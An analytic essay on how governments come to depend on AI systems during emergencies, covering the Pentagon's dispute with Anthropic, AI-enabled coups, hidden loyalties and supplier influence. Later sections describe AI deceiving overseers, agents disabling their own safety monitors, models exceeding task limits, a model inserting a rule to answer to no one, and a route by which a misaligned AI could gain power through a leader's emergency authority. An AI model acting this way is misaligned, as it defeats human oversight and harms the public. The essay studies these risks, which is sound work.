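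The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. A commander cannot make plans that depend on software that might refuse a lawful order. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of a critical system creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

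Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said he realised in January 2026 how much the military depended on Claude. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed, or refused a request, during the next raid. In Ma's article, he recalls that when he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it was a "whoa moment" for the whole leadership. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

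Michael had some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem. The fear of sudden loss had less support. Anthropic gave Lin evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts or change or shut down a model after the military has installed it. The Pentagon could therefore have kept running its existing copy for a while. It depended on Anthropic mainly for newer models and for the contractual right to use them.

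On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised the "exquisite capabilities" of Claude, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept any lawful use of it. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

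Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since a company can hardly be both a saboteur and a supplier the country cannot do without. That is a good argument against the claim that officials feared sabotage. But an official who needs a system and dislikes its supplier's terms has reason to make both threats, because he can either force the supplier to change the terms or find another supplier. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act.

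Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, but he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time, which suggests he still needed it for a while. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within half a day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

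Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael conceded that removing Claude would take work because it was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

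### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers, so the military could carry on with the phase-out. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed.

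The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the second designation and on 8 April refused to suspend it. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having a court manage "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

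Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis, explains the majority's reasoning. The judges accepted that Anthropic could not alter the military's version of Claude after deployment, but thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply changed versions. They excused the lack of a prior hearing because of the urgency, since the Iran war began within days of the dispute. Unlike Lin, they concluded that the government was responding to failed negotiations, not to Anthropic's public statements.

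The majority also gave little weight to the Pentagon's continued use of Claude. Anthropic had argued that officials would not keep using a system they believed was dangerous. That argument is strong against a claim of sabotage but weaker against a claim that the Pentagon had become too dependent on Claude, because a dependent user has to keep using the system until a substitute is ready.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The war made Claude harder to remove, but it also made judges more willing to let the government exclude Anthropic.

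### How the replacement went

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose AI models could run on its most secret networks from one to eight. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved, including everything on Maven, which he said had moved "months ago".

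Accounts of Claude's use in Maven conflict. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the military had been using it only a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. Michael may have meant that other models had become available in Maven while some users still had Claude, but no public record settles the matter.

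If the October statement is accurate, the phase-out took 220 days, 39 more than the six months Hegseth had allowed. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former US defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems are not "plug and play".

The replacements may be as good as Claude or better. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok far faster. But in March a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had a reason to praise the new suppliers, and the contractor may have had a reason to defend Claude. No one has published a test of the models on the same military tasks.

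On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities or in its supply chain, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That statement does not rule out other uses. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. Michael has called Mythos a separate national security matter.

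### What the president could and could not do

Trump could not remove Claude from the military at once, so he exempted the military in the same post in which he ended the use of Claude everywhere else. The main bombing campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, and removing Claude from the military took 220. The military therefore still had the system throughout the campaign, although the president had already rejected it. A leader who lost confidence in such a system during a short war would probably have to keep it until the war ended.

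However, he could set a date for its removal, and his officials largely carried out the order. Some staff delayed, and some expected the dispute to end and prepared to switch back. One official told Military Times that people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Claude's defenders in the Pentagon preferred it as a better tool, but they had nothing like the army that let the Tang eunuchs keep their positions.

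The order could work because several companies sold models of roughly similar ability. If Claude had been far ahead of its rivals, six months of preparation would have reduced the disruption much less. In April, the government seemed closer to that situation. News reports suggested that agencies were adopting Mythos, and the government was talking to Anthropic about working together.

The Pentagon did not go back to working without language models, and other companies' models now do work similar to what Claude did. The Ming emperor who abolished the chancellor's post still needed the work done. Similarly, a president who can replace any particular AI system may be unable to govern, or fight a war, without one.

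### An emergency purchase in the English health service

In one case from the pandemic, the product itself stayed. In March 2020 NHS England, the body that leads the health service in England, needed to know how many beds, ventilators and staff each hospital had. It set up a Covid-19 data store with help from several technology companies, including Palantir, the company behind Maven. Palantir charged £1 for its first few months of work. The government issued special notices requiring health bodies to share confidential patient information for dealing with the pandemic, and NHS England said it would destroy or return the data when the emergency ended.

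In December 2020 NHS England signed a two-year contract with Palantir worth about £23 million, which also allowed work unconnected with Covid-19. The news site openDemocracy and the campaign group Foxglove took legal action, and the government agreed not to extend the work beyond the pandemic without consulting the public. The special notices expired in the middle of 2022, but Palantir's software stayed in use, and in 2023 the company received a further contract of about £25 million to cover the move to a permanent system. That November, after an open competition, NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build the Federated Data Platform, which brings together hospitals' information, such as waiting lists, operating theatre use and discharges.

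The yearly value rose from about £12 million under the 2020 contract to about £47 million, though the later contract pays several companies and covers much more work.

The pandemic may not have been the main reason the health service bought the platform, even though the purchase looks like an emergency measure made permanent. The health service had struggled for decades to combine records held in separate systems, and would probably have bought something similar anyway. Other companies were free to bid, but by 2023 Palantir had worked with the health service's data for three years, and many officials were used to working with the company. A bidder can benefit in a competition from advantages it gained through earlier emergency work, and nobody can know who would have won without the pandemic.

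The platform provides data, not advice. It can show a manager which patients are waiting and which theatres are free, but the manager and the doctors decide who has an operation. It therefore provides little evidence about machines gaining authority. It does show that a tool can stay in place after its legal basis expires, because only the notices had an end date.

### Whether emergency measures tend to persist

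The best-known argument that emergency measures outlast the crisis comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the American government grew in jumps during the two world wars and the Depression. It shrank after each crisis, but not to the size it would have reached without one. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, a gear that turns in only one direction. He thought this happened because officials and businesses defended the new programmes that benefited them, courts had approved the new powers, and the public had grown used to them.

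Tax withholding is a wartime measure that outlasted the war. In 1943 Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages so that the government could collect money for the war faster, and employers still do this. Milton Friedman, who worked on the scheme at the Treasury and later became a leading critic of big government, came to regret it. Withholding probably lasted because employers had set up their payrolls to do it and the Treasury received its money sooner. In this respect it is more like a software system than a legal power.

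Critics point out that governments reverse much of their emergency expansion. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of the American economy in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, and fell to about 11 percent by 1948. Price controls and rationing ended within a few years of the war. Much of the later growth came in peacetime, from pensions and health care. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state, relative to its economy, than the United States did.

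Higgs replies that spending is the wrong indicator, because the more lasting change is in what people accept a government may do. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since someone looking for a surviving emergency measure can nearly always find one. A fair test would list every measure at the start of an emergency and count how many remained later. The American list of national emergencies comes close to this, and about half of those emergencies are still in effect.

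Unlike a legal power, software costs money to keep, and an old model soon falls behind newer ones. Particular products will therefore probably come and go while the use of AI continues, as happened at the Pentagon. In the English case Palantir stayed, perhaps because no minister wanted it gone as much as Trump wanted to be rid of Anthropic.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have a second supplier before the crisis. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, expected "minimal impacts" from the order against Anthropic because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any part of its work. Michael told Vincent that it would have been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

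More suppliers require more testing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, complain that the Pentagon went from one supplier to eight without adding the staff, equipment or legal capacity to evaluate them, while requiring its departments to adopt new models within 30 days of release. If each supplier released a model every three months, evaluators would face 32 a year instead of 4. A government that skips the testing can switch suppliers but knows less about what it is switching to. Two or three well-tested suppliers would probably give a leader most of the benefit of being able to switch. They also need to be in regular use, because staff who haven't practised with a substitute will be slow to switch to it in a war.

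A government can also make it easier to move its work to another supplier's system. It can insist on owning its data, prompts, workflows and records of past use, and keep them in formats that any supplier can read. Prompts are easier to move than older kinds of program because people write them in ordinary language. But two models may respond differently to the same prompt, so officials also need a set of past cases with known answers to test a replacement. Experts need time to build this set, and it must be kept secret, or suppliers could train their models to pass the test. Common formats may also mean giving up features that work only with one company's software.

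Staff can keep their skills by practicing without the system. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary, and brought the subject back in 2015 partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites. A ministry could work without its AI tools for one day a month, or about 5 percent of working days. The leader would also learn roughly what the ministry would lose by removing the system, without relying on the guesses of people who like it or sell it.

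Practising without the system cannot make up for lost staff. In the Georgetown study of Maven, about 20 people did work that had once taken more than 2,000. If the software failed, a cell of 20 officers could plan only a small share of the strikes, however well trained they were. A leader who wants a fallback must either pay for more people than she needs from day to day or accept that she would fight more slowly.

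The last remedy is to make AI tools expire along with the emergency powers used to buy them. A contract signed under those powers would end with the emergency unless an official who does not use the system reviewed it and approved a new contract through the normal process. Suppliers would probably charge more for work that might soon end, and staff would sometimes lose a useful tool. Renewal could also become a formality, as it has for national emergencies.

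An expiry date also has to allow for the time it takes to remove the system. If a declaration lapsed after 14 days, as the Cato Institute proposes for AI emergencies, a system that took 220 days to remove could outlast the emergency by almost seven months. The government would need to write the removal plan into the original purchase contract, with a named substitute and money to install it. A leader in a crisis will want to avoid the delay this would cause, so officials would do better to agree standard terms with several suppliers beforehand.

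## Whose power grows: the leader's, the supplier's or the system's

The Pentagon depended on Claude for months after the president had rejected it, but dependence gives someone power only when outcomes start to follow their wishes more closely than before. The one who gains power could be the leader who gives the orders, the supplier that builds or can alter the system, or, in a looser sense, the system itself.

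When a president signs an order that a chatbot recommended, it can be hard to tell whether the leader's power has grown, the supplier's or the system's. She may have wanted the order all along, the company may have built the chatbot to recommend it, or the model may lean that way for reasons nobody knows. One test is to find cases in which the leader, the supplier and the system would each produce a different outcome, and to check whose wishes the actual outcome follows. A model may have no wishes, so the test uses its tendencies instead, meaning results that it keeps producing whoever instructs it. Cases in which all three would produce the same outcome don't show whose power grew, and they are probably the majority.

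### How the leader could gain

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will concentrate power in the White House through five mechanisms.

1. **Emergency powers.** AI makes attacks on power grids, banks and water systems easier, so presidents have more crises over which to invoke emergency laws.
2. **Enforcement.** Software can find every visa overstay or tax error, so officials no longer have to choose which cases to pursue.
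3. **Information.** A president can send each citizen a different persuasive message at almost no cost, and American law hardly limits what the government itself may say.
4. **National security.** Opaque AI systems operate inside official secrecy, which the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", and they act too fast for Congress or the courts to intervene.
5. **Control of the executive branch.** A model of the president's opinions, the idea to which DiNapoli was responding, steers decisions at every level.

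Control of the executive branch strengthens the rest, because a president who declared an emergency could then direct every agency at once.

Rozenshtein thinks that emergencies used to limit themselves because wars ended and crises passed, and that AI would remove that limit by making the threat permanent. In his example, a foreign attack on infrastructure is over within 48 hours, but the government keeps monitoring networks and payments afterwards. Presidents already keep emergencies going for decades without AI, which weakens this part of his argument. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs, one of Rozenshtein's examples of presidential emergency power, four months after he gave the lecture.

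He mentions in passing that the president's own AI systems might soon be "determining what counts as an emergency". Suppose such a system reviews 100,000 suspicious network events a year, none of them a real attack. If it wrongly reports one in 10,000 as a national emergency, the president gets 10 false warnings a year, and if it wrongly reports one in 1,000, he gets 100. A president who wants an emergency can declare one without the system's warning, but a warning from an apparently neutral system would help him defend the declaration. A president who doesn't want one would struggle to ignore the warning, because he would take the blame if the attack were real. Who gains power depends on how the system's threshold for reporting an emergency is set. The White House might choose it, the company might set it by default, or it might emerge from training without anyone choosing it.

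Rozenshtein describes "TrumpGPT", a model that developers would train on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to reflect his views. Agencies would run their memos and decisions through it. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most engaged presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues. The model could supply a presidential opinion on everything else, such as wetland permits or the labelling of organic food. White House staff would show the president a sample of its decisions so that he could correct the model.

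If the president has no view on wetland permits, the model extrapolates from what he has said about other subjects, and the outcome depends on how it does so. Checking a sample of its decisions helps only with common mistakes. Suppose the model decides a million cases a year and the president checks five a day, or 1,825. If it misreads him in one case out of 20, he will see about 90 mistakes and can have it retrained. If it has a quirk that determines the outcome of one case in 1,000, he will see about two of the roughly 1,000 cases affected that year, and could easily take them for accidents.

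On 2 September 2025 American forces struck a boat off Venezuela a second time. Trump later said that he would not have wanted the second strike. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation between the two law professors, Goldsmith asked how a model could have known that. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered the strike if he expected no bad publicity. If two experts can't agree afterwards on what a president wanted, nobody can easily check whether a model got it right. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and said that the model would be most useful on minor matters, where no political appointee is trying to work out what the president wants.

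Goldsmith also objected that officials who deliberate bring out facts the president did not know, and that the government lacks the competence to build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein treated the value of deliberation as an open empirical question and largely accepted the point about competence. He fell back on a weaker and much more plausible claim, that the model needs to follow the president only somewhat better than officials do now and that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would matter.

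Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* disputes the premise that a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme. On a rival view of reform, officials need more freedom to respond to problems the leader can't see. If that is right, a perfectly obedient civil service would give a president more control but worse results. He might not notice, because the officials who used to tell him about problems would now repeat his own views.

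Automation may also reduce the president's control. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites an official inventory from April 2026 that lists 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, about half of them in operation or on trial. The count does not measure how much authority each use has. But a president who replaces officials with software he cannot easily remove faces less resistance from staff and becomes dependent on a supplier.

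### Systems loyal to one person

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes what a leader would gain by replacing officials with AI. Officials may refuse an illegal order, and the law protects them from dismissal if they do. They may fear prosecution under the next president and sometimes tell the press. AI systems would do none of this unless someone designed them to, and they could act before a court had time to intervene. The paper acknowledges that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch, and it proposes research on systems that would obey court orders or automatically report abuses to Congress.

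*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove a leader's need for human cooperation. Even dictators need soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse to obey.

- AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A government under threat might buy military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
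- They could have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive could order AI systems to build successors that secretly serve him, and those successors could pass the loyalty on until an army bought them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them for political strategy, weapons design or hacking.

Forethought expects wars, pandemics and natural disasters to push leaders into deploying AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. In one scenario in its report, a head of state creates the emergency himself, using AI to attack his own country's infrastructure and blaming a foreign power.

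The report suggests that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, that armies should buy it from several suppliers, and that independent auditors should search models for hidden loyalties. It acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some would-be rulers would try to seize power only if the opportunity already existed.

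In April 2025 Forethought said that all three dangers depended on AI much more capable than any that existed then. AI has improved quickly since, but open and hidden loyalties also require governments and armies to use it widely in place of people, which happens more slowly. The Pentagon has also approved several suppliers where it once had only Anthropic, so concentration has not gone entirely as the report feared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power does not by itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why elections, courts and other means of correction would fail.

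*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It argues that autonomous systems will break the law and act against the regime, that no government can punish them, and that automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. Forethought expects AI systems to obey, so which account is right depends largely on whether developers can make them do so reliably. Partial success seems more likely than either extreme. A system that obeys most of the time might be good enough for surveillance but too risky to use in a coup. Angry citizens may also have less power than usual, because strikes are less effective if machines can do the work.

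### How the supplier could gain

Starlink's role in Ukraine shows how a private owner can control something a government at war needs, though Starlink is not an AI system. Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs the satellite internet service and switched it on in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it to communicate and control drones. In September 2022 they wanted to use it to guide unmanned boats against the Russian fleet in Crimea, but found they had no coverage there. Martial law gave President Zelensky wide powers over people and property in Ukraine but none over an American company.

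Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency request to switch it on because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk also said that US sanctions prevented him from providing service in Crimea without government permission, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

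Ukraine did not get what it wanted in either version. If Musk made the choice, the outcome followed the supplier's wishes, but if the sanctions decided it, the outcome followed another government's rules and the supplier had less power than it seemed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive around Kherson later that September. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In March 2025 Musk said that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and promised that he never would. Even if that promise is sincere, a government that has to rely on it is in a weak position.

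A supplier of AI can steer advice as well as withhold it. In February 2025 users found that the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, included a line directing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In July, according to the New York Times, Musk apologised after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and promised a fix by morning. The next day Grok said the biggest threat was low birth rates, which Musk often warns about.

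Musk says that he wants Grok to seek the truth and that training on the internet and the mainstream press gave it a left-wing bias, which would mean he was removing a bias nobody had chosen. He may be right about particular answers, but an owner who can remove a bias overnight can also add one, and a president who asks the chatbot for advice sees only its answers, not the changes behind them. These changes affected the public version, and nobody has shown that they reached a government one. Days after the July change, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, and by December Trump was reportedly asking Grok about Venezuela.

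A supplier's control over a system depends on how the government gets it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it or change its answers at any time. Anthropic could not do either to the military's copy of Claude. Meta publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models, so anyone can run a copy. Rozenshtein notes that this left Meta unable to refuse when DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting office, reportedly used Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. A leader who worries most about the supplier's power should prefer a copy she controls, even though it will fall behind newer models.

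### When a tendency nobody chose decides

If outcomes repeatedly followed the system's tendencies against the wishes of both leader and supplier, that would be evidence that the system itself had gained influence. A single error is not enough. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 briefly directed armed forces in a way that nobody wanted, but there is no sign that it made this mistake regularly.

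Known biases of language models could sway a leader's decisions in ways that neither the leader nor the supplier wants. In 2023 Peiyi Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge pairs of answers and found that the order of the answers strongly affected its verdict. By changing the order, they could make it prefer a weaker model's answers to ChatGPT's own on 66 of 80 questions. A minister who asked such a system to choose between two plans might get whichever one her aide had listed first. She could detect the bias by asking again with the plans reversed.

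In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to make many choices between outcomes. Its choices implied that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended this. Other researchers have found that small changes in wording can alter the preferences models express, so the ranking may not reflect a stable tendency.

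Grok's case is hard to classify. In July 2025 users noticed that its newest version searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the model's instructions and said it had reasoned that it should match its company's views. If this explanation is true, nobody ordered the behaviour, but the answers would still have followed the owner's wishes. The test would count this as influence for the supplier, and I think that is correct, because Musk could benefit without giving an order.

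### An evacuation with three plans

Suppose a hurricane will reach a coastal state in two days and 60,000 residents have no car. The governor has declared an emergency, which lets her direct the evacuation, and her staff use a supplier's AI model to assign the buses.

| Whose preference | What it favours | People moved | Hospital and care-home patients moved (of 6,000) | River valley residents moved (of 5,000) |
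|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Patients first, though loading them is slow | 30,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Supplier | The highest total, which it can advertise | 40,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Model | Places where phone records show many people | 36,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

Neither the governor nor the supplier knows that the model treats the homes of older people in the river valley as empty. The model learned from the phone records of past evacuations, and few of these people carry smartphones.

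If the buses follow the governor's plan, she has gained power, because the system carries out her priorities faster than her staff could. If she asked for patients to go first and the system instead moved the most people, the supplier has gained power, because its priority replaced hers. If the buses barely visit the valley, the outcome follows a tendency in the system that neither she nor the supplier chose.

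One storm would not be enough evidence, because the governor might simply have changed her mind. Her staff could rerun the case afterwards, changing only her instructions, then only the supplier's settings, then only the model. If the plan changes only when they replace the model, the model's tendency determined the plan. They might also find that the valley gets buses as soon as the governor asks for them. In that case, she could have controlled the outcome all along but had no reason to ask, because the system's map showed the valley as empty.

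The test must also use the governor's priorities from before the system briefed her, since a briefing that wrongly described the valley as almost empty could lead her to sincerely prefer the model's plan. The supplier's wishes can be just as hard to establish. If its engineers knew about the missing phones and decided that better data would cost too much, the neglect of the valley was partly their choice.

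Real governments also involve more than three parties. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used for policing, surveillance or military targeting in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ sharply between kinds of government, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike. The harm came from choices by developers, administrators and users. Where many bodies shared a system, responsibility was too scattered for effective oversight. For such systems, the test may show that power has moved away from citizens without showing that any one party holds it.

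### How one gain can lead to another, or block it

A leader who replaces officials with obedient AI systems also removes the people most likely to notice when a system has gone wrong. In the evacuation, a county official who knew the valley would have asked where its buses were. A dominant supplier creates a similar risk, since a flaw in its model affects every agency that uses it.

An attempt to seize power would make this worse. Finnveden, who worked on the Forethought report, argues that someone who uses AI to stage a coup has to trust the AI with the power it seizes and cannot easily use people to check it, because most people oppose the coup. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. He also considers a case in which a leader believes he is in charge, but AI systems are using him temporarily because other governments find it easier to deal with a person. For a while, an outsider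 would see the leader's wishes carried out and conclude that he had gained power.

But leaders and suppliers also have strong reasons to keep a system under their control. A president who wants obedience will pay to find out when a system disobeys him, and a company loses customers if its product ignores instructions. When Grok began to praise Hitler in July 2025, xAI took the posts down and apologised within days. Some safeguards protect against both people who misuse a system and the system itself. For example, an auditor who searches a model for a hidden loyalty to its maker may also find aims that nobody gave it.

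In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the Forethought report, one commenter suggested that a human takeover might be the lesser evil if it prevented an AI takeover that would be ten times as bad. If the chance of an AI takeover were 20 percent, and 10 extra percentage points of human takeover replaced the other possible futures in proportion, they would remove 2 points of AI takeover while doing as much harm as 1 point. Finnveden replies that the replacement would not be proportional. A coup leader who kept power would mostly be in a world where AI obeyed people anyway, so the coup would mainly have replaced futures in which nobody took over. If it removed only half a point of AI takeover, it would do more harm than good. The post that opened the discussion also suggests that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover, which would contradict the calculation's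 assumption that an AI takeover is ten times as bad.

It is safer for the leader and the supplier to remain rivals than for either to control the other. The Pentagon and Anthropic each had reasons to examine what Claude did and to object in public, and their dispute produced court records that neither would have released voluntarily. If the leader owned the supplier, or the supplier controlled the leader, they would have much less reason to look for a fault that embarrassed them both.

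## If the AI system has aims of its own

In the evacuation example, the buses skipped the river valley because the model had learned from poor data, and they would go there once someone corrected the map. A misaligned AI, with aims that nobody intended, would be harder to correct. If staff fixed the map, the AI might falsely report that the valley road had flooded. Whether or not a system has desires, it has an aim in this sense if it keeps steering towards an outcome and finds another way when someone blocks one.

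Nobody has shown that any AI system advising a government has aims of its own. The argument that one could gain authority through leaders with emergency powers depends on the four premises that apply to any AI system, plus two more.

1. Emergencies concentrate power in a few people. The case for this is strong, at least for the United States.
2. Those people rely on AI. The evidence is fair for their staff, whose work resembles the experiments, and thin for the leaders themselves.
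3. Their reliance gives the system real authority. The evidence is mixed, since a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, but nobody can show that Grok changed the decision on Venezuela.
4. The reliance lasts. This is plausible for AI in general and doubtful for any one product, since the Pentagon replaced Claude and went on using language models.
5. The system has aims that differ from its users' aims. The case is weak for the systems of 2026 and disputed for later ones.
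6. No other check catches the difference. Existing checks have caught many faults, but nobody knows how many they have missed.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) laid out a more general argument in the same way. The first of his six premises is that people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans, and the last is a permanent catastrophe by 2070. He gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. In his argument, AI systems could gain power by any route. The emergency argument is narrower because a leader holds the power before the system has any influence over it.

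### How training could produce such aims

Developers train a language model by adjusting it in many small steps and keeping the changes that improve its score. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that a model that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because a high score would lead people to use and trust it. Developers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether a model seeks influence or simply does what people want.

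Christiano does not know how often training would produce such a model. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range would match what its developers intend. He takes some comfort from the fact that training is gradual, since a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

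Selecting models that behave well may not help, and he thinks a careless test could make things worse. Suppose one model in a hundred seeks influence. A safety test passes 90 percent of ordinary models and 99 percent of influence-seekers, which are better at working out what the test rewards. The share of influence-seekers among those that pass rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and after ten such tests it would be about 2.6 percent. A single test that every ordinary model passed and half of the influence-seekers failed would cut the share to 0.5 percent. A test's value therefore depends on whether it measures something a model cannot fake.

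There is good reason to doubt that current training produces models that patiently seek influence. Most training tasks are short, so training tends to reward quick success over plans that take years to succeed. A model trained this way might cut corners on a briefing, but it would have no reason to slowly win a president's trust. This reason for doubt may not last, because companies want models that can manage long projects and so have a reason to train them on longer tasks.

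### What developers disclosed in 2026

In 2026 developers reported many cases of models exceeding the limits of their tasks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models also got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

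Most of these cases only loosely fit the premise that an AI system has aims of its own. The models went too far in pursuing goals that people had set, such as solving a test, and critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on the companies' own security lapses. A system that overreaches in this way could still do great harm in an emergency, for instance if a leader told it to stop an epidemic and it ignored the legal limits on her orders. But it would be serving her goal badly rather than steering her towards a different one.

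A few disclosures come closer. During a test in the summer, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 kept trying to deceive a person after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and that the person was real. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less likely to act this way. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the tools that monitored them, and the company could not yet tell whether they had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

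In the strangest of six cases that OpenAI released in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, an unreleased model was summarising its own work so that it could continue later, and added an instruction that it did "not answer to corporations or governments". Outlook India's *You Are Freed* reports that OpenAI found unauthorised instructions in 27 summaries and called the behaviour extremely rare. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that the model then went back to work with no observable change. If the model had an aim of its own, its later behaviour would have shown it, so the instruction was probably just an odd piece of text.

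### Why the indirect route would suit such a system

An AI system with its own aims would face two obstacles, since no law gives it power and people can switch it off. It could get around the first by advising a leader with emergency powers, who already has the legal right to decide. If she closes a border on its advice, the order is binding because she signed it, and a court reviewing it will ask whether she had the power to issue it, not who thought of it. The system would not need its own force either, since police and soldiers obey her.

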